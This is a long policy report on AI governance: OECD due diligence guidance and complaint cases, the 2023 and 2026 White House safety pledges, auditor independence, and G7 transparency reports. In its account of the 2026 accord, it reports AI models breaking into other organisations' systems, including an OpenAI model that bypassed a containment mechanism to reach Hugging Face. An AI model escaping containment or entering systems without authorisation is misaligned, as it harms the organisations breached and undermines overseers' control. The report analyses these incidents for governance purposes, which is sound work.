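Some of the advice looks dated. The OECD names only one alignment technique for the training stage, inverse reinforcement learning, in which a system infers goals from the behaviour it observes. The leading developers mainly use other techniques.

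Step 4 is to track whether the measures work, for instance by documenting tests and commissioning periodic reviews, which may be internal. Step 5 is to communicate. For each significant release, Halden should publish the model's capabilities and limits, the main risks it found, and details of its evaluations, including the red-teaming. It should also report attempts to get round its safeguards. A note to the text exempts information that might endanger a company's competitive position, unless investors need it, so a developer with close competitors could withhold a lot.

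Step 6 is to provide a remedy or cooperate in one. The aim is to return people to the position they would have been in without the harm, and the options include compensation, medical care, an apology and shutting down the system. None of these could undo an epidemic, so protection against the worst risks depends almost entirely on the earlier steps.

The OECD presents most of these measures as examples that a company can adapt. It also suggests that customers and suppliers ask a high-risk developer what risks it has found and what it is doing about them. Investors, it suggests, could vote against directors or sell their shares if a company will not improve. A bank that wanted to license Halden's model could ask Halden those questions about risk before signing.

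### A guide to other rules without a list of risks

For each step, the OECD lists matching provisions in other frameworks. Under step 2, for example, it lists the EU AI Act's article on general-purpose models with systemic risk, three articles of South Korea's AI Basic Act and the relevant parts of the G7 code of conduct. A company that sells in Europe, South Korea and the United States could use these lists to plan one assessment for several sets of rules.

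*The OECD's new responsible AI guidance*, a post on the organisation's AI policy site, promotes the guidance as an "internationally agreed, government-backed tool". In *OECD Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI* (2026), Australia's National Contact Point (AusNCP) recommends it to companies that work in several countries and calls it the most comprehensive guidance on AI risk management available. The OECD warns, however, that matching provisions are not necessarily equivalent, and that companies should not treat the guidance as a blueprint for compliance.

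The lists also show a gap in the other rules. The OECD matches step 1, on policies and management, to 18 frameworks, but step 6, on remedies, to only seven. The EU AI Act, the South Korean law and the G7 code are missing from the list for step 6. A company could comply with all three and still have no way to compensate someone its model had harmed.

Civil society groups and unions wanted the OECD to say more about the harm AI can cause. In *New OECD Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI*, OECD Watch welcomes the guidance's six steps and its emphasis on consulting affected people, but calls its failure to identify the many human and environmental risks of AI a serious gap. OECD Watch also objects that the guidance does not single out governments as users, and potential misusers, of AI, and only hints at the gaps in other laws and standards. The Trade Union Advisory Committee, which represents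 unions at the OECD, makes a related complaint in *‘Risk-agnostic’ approach of new OECD AI guidance a missed opportunity for workers*.

"Risk-agnostic" is the OECD's own description of the text. The organisation chose not to include a fixed list of risks so that the text would stay current as knowledge and policy change. The text does mention many harms in passing, such as data centres that drain local water supplies, chatbots that encourage self-harm, and the distress of workers who label graphic images. It also names police forces and intelligence agencies as types of user, and advises companies to avoid using AI to repress peaceful protest. OECD Watch's request for a systematic treatment of these risks is therefore better supported than its suggestion that the OECD overlooked governments.

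The omission could matter in a complaint. The OECD offers the guidance to National Contact Points to help them decide cases, so a complainant could ask why Halden had set no risk thresholds or published no evaluations. But without an agreed list to point to, someone complaining about an unusual harm would have to show that Halden should have foreseen it.

### From complaint to final statement

Suppose the police use Halden's address model, and officers keep visiting the same homes for no good reason. A residents' association could complain to the National Contact Point in the country where the harm occurred or where Halden has its headquarters, as Accountability Console's *OECD NCP* explains. If both countries have an office, the two agree which will lead. In 2025 the headquarters office led 10 of the 15 closed cases of this kind, partly because complainants often want a company to change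 its policy at headquarters.

For most frontier developers, the headquarters office is the American one. It has two to three full-time staff, above the average of 1.8, and received 16% of all complaints between 2023 and 2025, more than any other office. It has traditionally declined to rule on whether a company observed the Guidelines. A complainant who wants a finding against OpenAI or Anthropic might therefore do better to file in a European country where the harm also occurred.

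The lead office begins with an initial assessment. The UK National Contact Point's *Initial assessment* (2025), on a trade union's complaint about a bank, explains that this stage decides whether the issues merit further examination, not whether the company did anything wrong. Even so, 26 of the 56 cases that the offices closed in 2025 had been turned down at this stage. The offices accepted 86% of those from non-governmental organisations but only 39% of those from individuals, who, the OECD suggests, may struggle to build a viable case. A man whose home the model had flagged would be wise to find an organisation to complain with him.

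If the office accepts the complaint, it offers to help the two sides reach an agreement, usually through mediation. Halden could refuse. The office cannot summon a company, demand its documents or fine it, but it can examine the complaint without Halden and publish a final statement with recommendations. Some offices also issue a determination, a finding on whether the company observed the Guidelines. They do this most often when a company has refused to take part or the talks have failed.

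Refusals fell from 64% of the cases that ended without agreement in 2023 to 59% in 2024 and 39% in 2025. Companies may prefer a private discussion to a critical statement that they had no part in. The closest the system comes to a penalty is that 17% of the offices report companies' involvement in complaints to the officials who decide on export credits, trade missions and similar support.

### Uber, Telenor and Shein

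In April 2021 an international alliance of app-based drivers complained to the Dutch office about Uber. Mediation never took place because the two sides could not agree on its terms. In its final statement of 21 May 2025, the office found that Uber had failed to observe the Guidelines in three ways. Uber had not done enough due diligence on whether drivers earned a living wage, and it had not properly involved drivers in decisions about their working conditions. Its system for blocking drivers' accounts also lacked transparency, protection against discrimination and an effective way to complain. In assessing the blocking system, the office considered the risks of algorithmic decisions and the allegations of racial bias.

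The Uber case is the closest of the three to AI, because it shows that a National Contact Point is willing to judge how a company uses automated decisions. The office recommended changes and planned to follow up a year later.

Telenor, a Norwegian telecoms company, faced a complaint in July 2021 on behalf of 474 civil society groups in Myanmar over the sale of its local network to M1 Group, a Lebanese investment company. The complaint said that M1's owners had a history of business in authoritarian countries. Mediation led to a memorandum of understanding, which included a study of Myanmar's communications sector and talks about a relief scheme for people put at risk by their digital records. The two sides then disagreed about the scheme. On 11 December 2025 the Norwegian office found that Telenor's human rights due diligence had been insufficient and recommended that it keep working on the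 scheme, which could include financial support. An AI company that sold a business along with its users' conversations could face a similar complaint.

The third case shows that the system can cover companies from countries that do not take part in the Guidelines. Two French members of parliament complained in June 2023 about Shein, an online fashion retailer that the OECD describes as Chinese-Singaporean. Neither China nor Singapore takes part, but the French office could act because Shein operates in France. Mediation failed, and on 29 September 2025 the office found that Shein had not observed several provisions. Shein disputed the analysis. By the same reasoning, an office could take a complaint about DeepSeek if the company operated in that office's country.

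The French office noted that Shein had worked to formalise a sustainability policy since the complaint. French regulators and legislators were also putting pressure on the company in those years, so the complaint was at most one of several possible causes.

There is no sign yet of a comparable case about a frontier model. None of the cases the OECD describes in its report on 2025 involves one, and none of the ten complaints on the front page of OECD Watch's database names an AI developer. Companies that build frontier models have faced complaints about their other businesses. In 2021, for example, Rohingya refugee groups filed a complaint against Meta over Facebook's role in Myanmar.

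These records are incomplete, so a complaint about a frontier model may exist. The offices received 13 new cases in the information and communication sector in 2025, nearly double the historical average. The OECD includes AI companies in that sector but does not list the companies involved in those cases. The offices do not always publish names either. For example, the title of the British assessment refers only to "a UK bank".

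### How often complaints lead to change

National Contact Points closed 56 cases in 2025. They had accepted 30 of these, and helped the parties reach agreement in seven. Mediation took place in 40% of the accepted cases, but only a quarter of the mediated cases ended in agreement, so some of the seven agreements presumably came from less formal talks. In 2023, 73% of mediated cases ended in agreement. The rate may have fallen because more companies now agree to mediation, including more with little intention of settling.

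The offices also issued seven determinations, all against the company, and made recommendations in 83% of the cases they concluded. Few offices follow up afterwards. Sixteen of the cases concluded in 2024 included plans for follow-up, but in 2025 the offices reported following up on recommendations in only six cases. The company had carried out all the recommendations in two of these cases and none in another two. In the remaining two, the office set out both sides' views without reaching a conclusion.

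Two confirmed cases of full compliance in a year is a poor record, though it probably understates the system's effect. Some companies change a policy to settle a complaint, and others act long after it ends. In 2022 the British office found that Bonsucro, which certifies sugar producers, had breached the Guidelines by readmitting a member accused of human rights violations in Cambodia. The finding had no legal force, but it seems to have kept the parties from dropping the dispute. The office contacted them again in September 2024, talks resumed in January 2025, and they reached an agreement almost six years after the original complaint.

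OECD Watch's figures for complaints from civil society are similarly low. Its *Analysing community and NGO-led complaints concluded in 2024* counts three agreements through the offices that year and one outside the process. Its next review, *State of Remedy 2025* (2026), reports that many complaints contributed to remedies or changes in business practice, but that performance varies between countries. It concludes that voluntary standards are not enough to make companies act responsibly and calls for binding regulation. OECD Watch campaigns for such laws, but the OECD's own numbers on follow-up support its argument.

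The offices' workload is growing faster than their staff. They received 120 complaints in 2025, more than double the previous record, and individuals filed 71% of them. Staff across the 52 offices rose from 83 to 93 full-time equivalents, and the smallest offices have only a tenth of a full-time post. Cases that ended in 2025 took 29 months on average, about twice the 12 to 14 months that the OECD recommends.

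At that pace, a complaint about GPT-5.6 filed at its launch in June 2026 would end in November 2028, by which time OpenAI would almost certainly have replaced the model. A complaint about how the company decides when a model is safe to release would stay relevant for longer. The drivers' complaint about Uber likewise concerned standing practices, which were still in place four years later.

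## Pledges made to the White House in 2023 and 2026

The White House obtained broad pledges on AI safety from particular companies under President Biden in 2023 and under President Trump in 2026, whereas neither the United Nations nor the OECD asked any particular AI company to sign anything. The companies made these promises to a single government, so the pledges are not interstate norms, but the 2023 text helped shape later international ones. The Biden administration consulted 20 other governments about that text before announcing it. The G7 code, which followed in October 2023, covers much of the same material. The commitments that companies made at Seoul in May 2024 include a list of good practices that matches all eight items in the 2023 text, several of them almost word for word.

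### The eight commitments of 2023

In May 2023 Biden and Vice President Harris met the chief executives of Google, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023). Those four companies signed the voluntary commitments in July, along with Amazon, Inflection and Meta. Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI followed in September. Apple became the sixteenth signatory in July 2024, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions and Receives Additional Major Voluntary Commitment* (2024).

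The companies promised to:

1. test their models for dangers such as help with biological weapons or cyberattacks, using both staff and outsiders
2. share information about risks with governments and with one another
3. protect unreleased model weights from hackers and insiders
4. reward outsiders who find and report flaws
5. help people recognise AI-generated sound and images, for instance through watermarks
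6. publish what their models can and cannot do, and what they are suitable for
7. do research on risks to society, such as discrimination and loss of privacy
8. develop AI that helps with major problems such as climate change and cancer.

Some of the pledges are easy to act on. The White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023) lets a company reward outsiders by setting up prizes or adding its AI systems to an existing bug bounty programme. Others are vague. The item on societal risks includes a general commitment to "empowering trust and safety teams" but does not specify how much power or money would be enough.

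The July pledges were also narrow, covering only models more powerful overall than any then on the market, including GPT-4 and Claude 2. A company that kept releasing models slightly weaker than GPT-4 would have had no obligations under them. For the companies that signed in September, the White House changed the scope to models more powerful than the company's own best. The pledges were to last until regulation on the same issues came into force. Trump revoked Biden's main executive order on AI in January 2025, but the companies' pledges stayed in place.

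### Scoring 16 companies on 30 indicators

Nobody was responsible for checking whether the companies kept their commitments. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) tried to find out from public documents. They divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, using the White House text's wording, and applied each indicator to all 16 companies, making 480 decisions in total. They used only what the companies had published by 31 December 2024, excluding leaks, press reports and outside analysis. Where an indicator concerned a particular model, they assessed the company's flagship.

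The indicator on trust and safety teams shows how the scoring worked. A company earned the point if it explicitly identified such a team and its documents indicated that the team had adequate resources or the authority to deal with risks. Two researchers scored each company separately and had to supply a source and a quotation. If they disagreed, all four researchers discussed the case and settled it. Of the companies scored, which included OpenAI, only Google and Inflection earned the point. Both had made safety assessments part of their pre-launch process and had authorised their teams to use a full range of tools against malicious users.

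The two scorers agreed on 363 of the 480 decisions (about 76%), which is not especially high for yes-or-no decisions. Wang and colleagues attribute much of the disagreement to the vagueness of the commitments, which seems fair.

OpenAI scored highest, with 25 of the 30 points (83.3%), followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (76.7%) and Microsoft (73.3%). Amazon and Meta each scored 66.7%, and IBM scored 53.3%. Nvidia and Salesforce each scored 50%. Adobe apparently did too, because the paper lists it at 36.7% but the group averages only work out if the figure is 50%. Cohere scored about 43%. Inflection, Palantir, Scale AI and Stability AI each scored 36.7%, and Apple scored lowest, with 13.3%. The average in the published results is 53.3%, though summaries of the study give figures from 52% to 54%.

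The companies scored lowest on protecting model weights, averaging 17%, and eleven of the 16 scored zero. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft did best, with two of the three available points each, and only Anthropic disclosed a programme for detecting insider threats. The paper also gives an average of 22.9%, but this does not fit the individual scores. The average for rewarding outside reports of flaws was 34.4%, with eight companies scoring zero. This is odd, because companies have every reason to publicise a bounty if they want people to report flaws.

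All 16 companies had joined a forum for sharing information, but only seven could show that their forum shared information about risks. Nine shared information with other companies, and two, OpenAI and Anthropic, shared it with the government. Every company reported its models' capabilities, which also helps market them. None earned the point for helping citizens understand the technology.

### What the scores cannot show

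A zero means the researchers found no adequate public evidence. Apart from the item on public reporting, the pledge did not require companies to publish what they had done, so a company may have kept its word without disclosing it. Companies can most easily justify silence about security, so the 17% average for security probably understates what they do by more than the other averages. Still, at least one company met each of the three security indicators, so the others could presumably disclose something without helping thieves.

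In other respects the scores are too generous. The highest average, 92.2%, is for marking AI-generated sound and images, but half of the companies earned these points automatically because they did not make models that produce either. The eight companies that did averaged about 84%. The four points for marking are worth 13.3% of the total, as much as Apple's entire score.

Under the study's rules, companies lost no points for conduct that contradicted a pledge. Meta's partnerships with child safety organisations earned it the point for protecting children, even though encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some abuse. OpenAI earned the point for advancing safety research, although in May 2024 it had broken up the team responsible for its long-term safety research. One of the team's leaders resigned, complaining publicly that safety had taken second place to products.

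The larger problem is that a point does not show that the pledge changed anything. In one search, the researchers looked for what each company had done "since the beginning of 2023", six months before anyone signed. Some practices that fit the pledge are older than it. OpenAI had outside experts test GPT-4 before its release in March 2023, and Adobe and Microsoft helped found the main industry group for labelling the origin of digital content in 2021.

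The scores also suggest that the pledge described what some companies were already doing. The four companies whose chief executives went to the White House in May 2023 have the four highest scores. The July signatories averaged 69%, against 44.6% for those who signed in September. Wang and colleagues suggest that the early signatories' business practices fitted the commitments better. Both groups had more than 15 months before scoring, so a lack of time is an unlikely explanation. But the early group also includes most of the richest developers, which can afford more safety staff and write more documents, so the scores do not prove that the text was tailored to them.

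Two steps in the data are more plausibly effects of the pledge. In July 2023, five days after signing it, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI announced the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for sharing safety practices. The pledge called for companies to set up or join such a forum, and customers had no obvious reason to want one. The companies may have planned the pledge and the forum together, but even then the pledge is part of the explanation. Forum members averaged 74.4% in the study, compared with 40.7% for the other companies.

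The other step came in August 2024, when OpenAI and Anthropic signed agreements with the US AI Safety Institute, a government testing body. The agreements gave the institute access to new models before and after release, and by December it and its British counterpart had published test results for one model from each company. Such government checks are rare in this field. But the institute was created in November 2023, around the time of the Bletchley summit and after the companies had made their pledge. Its creation probably mattered more than the pledge to share information, which 14 other signatories had also made and could not show they had kept.

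Wang and colleagues recommend that future pledges be more precise, fit each company's role, and require public evidence, such as a report on each commitment six months after signing.

### The accord of 29 September 2026

The 2026 pledge followed several alarming incidents. An OpenAI model had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, after bypassing a mechanism meant to keep it off the open internet. According to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026), Anthropic had reported four cases in which its models entered other organisations' systems without authorisation, and Meta had disclosed an incident of its own. The pledge also came five weeks before midterm elections. *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (The Straits Times, 2026) cites a poll in which 73% of respondents worried that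 AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which some reports call the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, is two pages long, including a page of signatures. It sets out four layers of control for companies that train and deploy frontier models:

- Internal controls should monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, during both training and deployment. They should cover cyber, biological and chemical risks, and keep models from hacking into systems.
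- A team inside the company should check that these controls work and that somebody fixes the problems they reveal.
- An independent external auditor or evaluator should assess the controls as well.
- An independent committee of the board should receive reports from all of these people and make sure the company acts on them.

The 2026 pledge is much narrower than the 2023 pledge. It omits watermarks, discrimination, privacy, bug bounties and the general promise to publish what models can do. But it covers boards of directors and the auditing of a company's controls, which the 2023 pledge did not.

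Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, which is now part of SpaceX, signed the 2026 pledge. Microsoft and Amazon did not, although both had signed in 2023. Both train their own models and run other developers' models in their data centres. Only five of the 16 earlier signatories signed again. No developer based outside the United States signed, so the pledge does not cover DeepSeek or Moonshot AI.

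Deutscher (2026) points out in *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord* that the leading developers already had internal controls of this kind, and that OpenAI's had failed to contain the model that attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI had also had a board committee on safety since 2024, so a new committee at a company without one would be stronger evidence of the accord's influence.

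There is no penalty for breaking the accord. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, reports that the White House announced no means of enforcing it. Trump named the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA as agencies that could deal with misuse, but not the Federal Trade Commission. The commission polices deceptive claims by businesses, so it would be the natural agency to pursue a company that signed the accord and did nothing to keep its pledges. The omission may mean little, because Andrew Ferguson, whom Trump made chair of the commission in 2025, helps lead the task force that oversees the accord.

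That task force, which the government calls the Super Intelligence Force, has no statutory authority, according to *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* (Stan, 2026). In October it told developers to report incidents and warned that it would not tolerate "a failure to take responsibility" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). It would have to rely on other parts of the government to act on that warning. Developers know that other agencies have such powers, because the Commerce Department used export controls against Anthropic in June.

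### The deadlines set in December

The accord itself contained no dates. On 3 December, after a meeting between the task force and the six companies, the White House published some. Stan lists what each company has now agreed to do:

| What each company is to do | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Set up a team of its own to watch over the safety of its models | End of December 2026 |
| Engage an outside auditor | End of December 2026 |
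| Announce a roadmap, with dates, for its technical controls | End of December 2026 |
| Adopt minimum standards of its own for the controls | End of January 2027 |
| Try to convene an independent committee of the board to check compliance | End of January 2027 |

The accord is easier to test than the 2023 pledge because it sets dates. If a company that has never had an outside safety auditor hires one in the last week of December, the accord is the obvious explanation. The roadmap must be announced, so anyone will be able to read it. The internal team and the minimum standards are harder to confirm, since a company can report that it has them without showing them. The board meeting is only an aim, so a company that misses the date has not violated the accord.

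The steps are also in an awkward order, because each company will hire its auditor a month before it must have any standards for the auditor to check. The auditor might therefore help write those standards.

### A first step, or companies choosing their own auditors

At the signing, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, defended the accord to reporters as "a start" and said it was not the only thing the companies would ever do, according to Duball. The December deadlines are evidence for his view, since the original text had no dates and a short timetable followed within ten weeks. Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, an article for the libertarian Cato Institute, also calls the accord in many ways a positive step towards self-regulation, but notes that other questions about governing frontier AI remain open. Congress is deadlocked and Trump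 opposes new federal legislation, so the realistic alternative in the short term may have been no federal standard.

*CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026) reports that the head of the task force, Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton, may allow the industry to set up a self-regulatory organisation for safety and security standards. The US securities industry has had one for decades, but it can fine and expel brokers, and a government agency supervises it. An AI organisation without those powers and that supervision would only be a group of competitors setting their own standards.

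Alex Pascal, who runs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, rejects this approach. He told NPR, in remarks Duball quotes, that only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers will reduce the risks. The government may also be unwilling to confront these companies. The Straits Times reports that Greg Brockman, who signed for OpenAI, and his wife gave $25 million in 2025 to a political committee aligned with Trump.

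Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that the accord does not define who may carry out an assessment, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two companies could therefore keep the same promise with audits of very different quality. This gap is real, although Desai runs a firm that sells accredited AI assessments and would benefit from stricter rules on who qualifies.

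Suppose Halden, the fictional developer, had signed. In December it hires a consultancy, which spends January helping to draft Halden's minimum standards. Halden then asks the consultancy to audit the controls on the public version of its model, but not on the more powerful version its own engineers use. In April the consultancy reports that the controls work. Halden has kept its promise, even though its auditor helped write the standards and never examined the riskier model.

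Companies also choose and pay the auditors of their financial accounts, so the arrangement could work. But after the accounting scandals of the early 2000s, Congress required an independent committee of the board to hire the auditor, barred auditors from selling certain other services to the same client, and created a public body to inspect auditors' work. The AI accord has a version of the board committee, but does not have it choose the auditor. The accord has no equivalent of the other two measures.

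Good experimental evidence on how much this matters comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where heavily polluting factories had to have an annual environmental audit and each factory picked and paid its own auditor. For *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the state regulator to change this system for about half of 473 factories, chosen at random. The researchers randomly assigned auditors to these factories, paid the auditors a fixed fee from a central fund and had other engineers repeat some of the measurements. In the second year, these auditors also earned more if their readings were accurate.

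Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the particulate limit, when 59% actually did. Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to pass a factory that was over the limit. The factories they visited also cut their pollution, and the worst polluters accounted for most of the reduction.

These audits were compulsory and the regulator could punish factories, so auditors probably faced more pressure to be lenient than they will under the accord, where a bad report has no legal consequence. An AI auditor would still want to be hired again. Repeating the measurements would also be harder, because there is no standard way to measure whether a model's controls would stop it from hacking another company, as there is for particulates in a chimney. A self-regulatory organisation could make the two simplest changes, assigning auditors and paying them from a common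 fund, without a new law or a new test.

### What the chemical industry's pledge achieved

The closest precedent for a pledge of this kind is Responsible Care, which the US chemical industry adopted in the late 1980s. A leak at a Union Carbide pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, had killed thousands of people in 1984, and the industry wanted to restore public trust and head off regulation. Its trade association required members to subscribe to principles and detailed codes on pollution, plant safety and other matters. In the early years, the association did not require outside verification or expel companies for failing to comply.

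In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, King and Lenox (2000) tested whether members became cleaner. US law requires plants above a certain size to report how much of each listed toxic chemical they release each year, whether or not they belong to a programme. King and Lenox weighted the chemicals by toxicity and compared each plant's emissions with those expected for its size and line of business. They followed members and non-members into the mid-1990s.

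They found that dirtier companies were more likely to join Responsible Care, and they found no evidence that membership sped up improvement. If anything, members improved more slowly than non-members. The whole industry was getting cleaner over those years, so a member could have truthfully reported falling emissions and credited the program, and only the comparison with non-members showed that the credit was undeserved.

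Their explanation was that a programme without penalties attracts companies that want the reputation without the expense. *Industry Self-Regulation and Adverse Selection* (Lenox and Nash, 2003) compared four trade associations' programmes and found that one in the forest and paper industry, which did expel members, avoided this problem. A later study of Responsible Care, *Does Industry Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?* (Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, 2013), took more care to compare similar plants and found a more negative result than the original study. It estimated that members' plants emitted about 16% more toxicity-weighted pollution than they would have outside the programme.

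The same two researchers found that Responsible Care worked much better against accidents, estimating in *Testing the Effects of Self-Regulation on Industrial Accidents* (2013) that it cut the likelihood of an accident at a member's plant by more than half. One plausible reason is that an explosion destroys the company's own plant and makes the news, whereas routine pollution mostly harms the neighbours. A voluntary code may help a company do what it already has good reason to do, by spreading know-how and giving its safety managers an argument to use with their bosses.

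By that reasoning, the accord should work best against dangers that would hurt the developers themselves, such as stolen weights or a model that breaks into another company and leads to a lawsuit. It should do less about harm that is spread thinly or hard to trace to one company. OpenAI already faces a class action over the Hugging Face breach, but self-interest has limits even with dangers of this kind. Duball cites a New York Times report that OpenAI ignored staff concerns about security months before the breach, while executives pushed for faster testing.

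It is less clear that the accord has attracted the wrong companies. In Wang and colleagues' data, the companies that signed first in 2023 also had the most documented progress, the opposite of what happened in chemicals. But those data measure documents, whereas King and Lenox measured emissions. Their method depended on a law that required companies that had not joined to report as well, and no such record exists for AI. If Microsoft and Amazon had to publish the same safety figures as the six signatories, researchers could eventually compare the two groups. Without those figures, if a signatory reports progress after January 2027, nobody will be able to tell whether it would have made the same progress without signing.

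Research on environmental self-regulation helps explain when companies keep promises like these. Short and Toffel (2010), in *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, studied American industrial facilities that had told the Environmental Protection Agency they would police their own compliance. Facilities were more likely to follow through if regulators inspected them and their competitors heavily. They were less likely to if they had a poor compliance record or had made the promise under an explicit threat of sanctions.

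The accord's six signatories are not heavily inspected. No federal agency routinely inspects AI developers. Some states now require them to publish safety information, but that is lighter supervision than a chemical plant gets. It is debatable whether the companies signed under threat. Nobody is known to have threatened them over the accord, but Anthropic had lost the use of two models to export controls three months earlier, and the other companies had seen it happen. On this evidence, the companies will probably meet the deadlines for steps that outsiders can see, such as hiring an auditor and announcing a roadmap. There is much less reason to expect them to give that auditor full access or to delay a profitable model because of what the auditor finds.

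## The G7 code of conduct and its public reports

The G7 is a group of large democracies: Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States. The European Union also takes part. At a summit in Hiroshima in May 2023, G7 leaders started the Hiroshima AI Process, a series of talks about the rapid spread of generative AI. That October, they published a code of conduct for organisations that develop advanced AI systems. Unlike the White House pledges, the code is a norm agreed between states, but it is soft law, which is not legally binding.

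### Eleven actions and no signatories

Under the code, a developer should:

1. find, assess and reduce risks throughout a system's life, including before release
2. look for weaknesses, incidents and misuse after release
3. publish what its systems can and cannot do, and what they are suitable for
4. share information about risks and incidents with other companies, governments and researchers
5. adopt and disclose policies for managing risk
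6. invest in security, including protection against insiders
7. develop ways to identify AI-generated content, such as watermarks
8. give priority to research that reduces risks to society, safety and security
9. give priority to AI that helps with problems such as climate change, health and education
10. help develop and adopt international technical standards
11. take care over training data, and protect personal data and intellectual property.

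The code's main additions to the 2023 White House commitments are its items on technical standards and data. The code sets no numerical limits, so each developer decides how much testing or security is enough.

In December 2023 the G7's digital ministers adopted a wider policy framework, which combined the code with a set of principles for everyone who designs, deploys or uses AI. That history comes from Bogen, Kerry and colleagues (2026), in *The HAIP Reporting Framework*, an assessment by the Brookings Institution and the Center for Democracy & Technology, two Washington research groups. (HAIP stands for the Hiroshima AI Process.)

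No company signed the code when the G7 published it, so outsiders could not tell which developers had accepted it or were following it. The G7 had anticipated this and promised in the code to propose ways of monitoring it. Italy, which held the G7 presidency in 2024, made monitoring a priority. In the Trento Declaration of 15 March 2024, the ministers committed to monitoring the code and asked the OECD to work out how. The G7 has no permanent staff, whereas the OECD has a large secretariat that already worked on AI policy.

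According to the G7 Italian Presidency's *Overview of the OECD pilot of the Hiroshima artificial intelligence process reporting framework* (2024), 20 organisations in 10 countries tested a draft questionnaire between July and September 2024. The OECD launched the final version on 7 February 2025. It was meant to monitor only organisations that choose to apply the code.

### What a company must answer

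The 2025 questionnaire has 39 questions in seven parts, which cover risk assessment, security, public documentation, internal governance, labelling of AI content, safety research and benefits to society. The OECD's *Reporting framework for the Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct* links each part to particular actions in the code. The part on security includes questions about how a company protects unreleased model weights, how often it reviews its security measures, and whether it has a programme for detecting insider threats.

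The OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0* requires a company to answer every question, attest that its answers are accurate to the best of its knowledge, and report again at least every 12 months. Only the boxes for further comments are optional. But an answer can consist of a link, a reference to an earlier answer or the words "not applicable". TELUS Digital, a Canadian technology company, marked several sections as not applicable because it does not deploy advanced AI systems. The OECD also tells companies to leave out confidential and proprietary information, so a company can answer every question and still withhold a great deal.

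OECD staff check that the company comes from an eligible country, that it has answered all the questions and that its links work. They then publish the report in full. They may ask for supporting information that the public will not see, but they do not assess whether the answers are true. A company that commits to the code and completes the questionnaire gets its name and logo on the OECD's website under the HAIP brand. The OECD states that this listing does not endorse the company's practices or certify that the company complies with the code.

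The only penalty is removal from the list, which the OECD can impose if a company's report turns out to be untrue or its conduct does not match the report. The OECD does not look for such mismatches itself, so it would probably have to rely on a journalist, a researcher or a member of staff to find one.

### Who reported in 2025

The first 19 reports came out in April 2025, according to *Reporting Framework*, from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications. The OECD's *A milestone in international AI transparency* lists the participating organisations, which include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft. Several large Japanese companies also took part, as did some much smaller organisations, such as a preparatory school in South Korea.

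TELUS Digital followed in May, and five more organisations reported between October and December, bringing the total to 25. One of the five was Amazon, whose report appeared on 31 October. The CADE's *OECD introduces reporting system for G7 Hiroshima AI code of conduct implementation* lists Amazon among the companies that had pledged to join the first round, for which the OECD expected reports by 15 April.

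Meta, xAI, Nvidia and the French developer Mistral AI did not report. DeepSeek and Moonshot AI were ineligible because they are Chinese. An organisation's country must belong to the OECD or the Global Partnership on AI, a related group of governments, or have adopted the OECD's recommendation on AI, and China meets none of these conditions. Four of the eight frontier developers that the Center for American Progress named reported in the first round.

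The G7 has recruited a wider group of 57 countries that back the Hiroshima process, but Bogen and colleagues found that the eligibility rule also excluded organisations from 13 of them, including the United Arab Emirates, from reporting. Even on the task force that helped the OECD design the questionnaire, fewer than half of the 17 organisations had filed a report.

### Two answers about incidents

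One question is whether and how a company shares information about AI incidents with others, and whether it reports them publicly. The answers from OpenAI and Anthropic show that a company may answer completely while committing to little.

OpenAI's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) says that the company shares such information "when appropriate". OpenAI might contact customers, partners or researchers directly, disclose information to regulators where the law requires it, or publish a post about an incident with a broader impact. It also takes part in voluntary schemes for sharing test results, and says it balances transparency against security and confidentiality.

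Anthropic's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) answers the same question mainly by referring readers to a section of the company's Transparency Hub, a group of web pages about its practices. The only specific fact it adds is that Anthropic, as a founding member of the Frontier Model Forum, has signed an agreement on sharing information about threats, vulnerabilities and advances in capability.

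Anyone can check some of this by looking for OpenAI's public posts about incidents, and the Forum could confirm that the agreement exists. But neither answer gives the number of incidents, the share that the company disclosed or a deadline for telling the people affected. After the Hugging Face breach, a reader therefore couldn't use the 2025 report to find out how quickly OpenAI had promised to warn a victim. The OECD would also struggle to delist a company over a late warning, because "when appropriate" allows almost any delay.

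The companies were also asked whether they document their responses to incidents. OpenAI said it keeps investigation logs and reviews of what went wrong, partly as evidence for outside audits against two security standards, ISO 27001 and SOC 2. Those audits are the closest thing to an independent check in either company's answers on incidents. But the public cannot see the records, and the standards cover how information is protected, not whether a model behaves safely. Anthropic again referred readers to its Hub.

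Anthropic's report is 10 pages long, compared with 30 for OpenAI's and 60 for Microsoft's, according to the appendix by Bogen and colleagues. Page counts are a poor measure of which company discloses more, because Anthropic's report links to details published elsewhere. But a company can edit the linked pages, so a reader in 2026 cannot be sure of seeing what Anthropic was referring to in April 2025. This makes it harder to tell whether the company has changed anything since.

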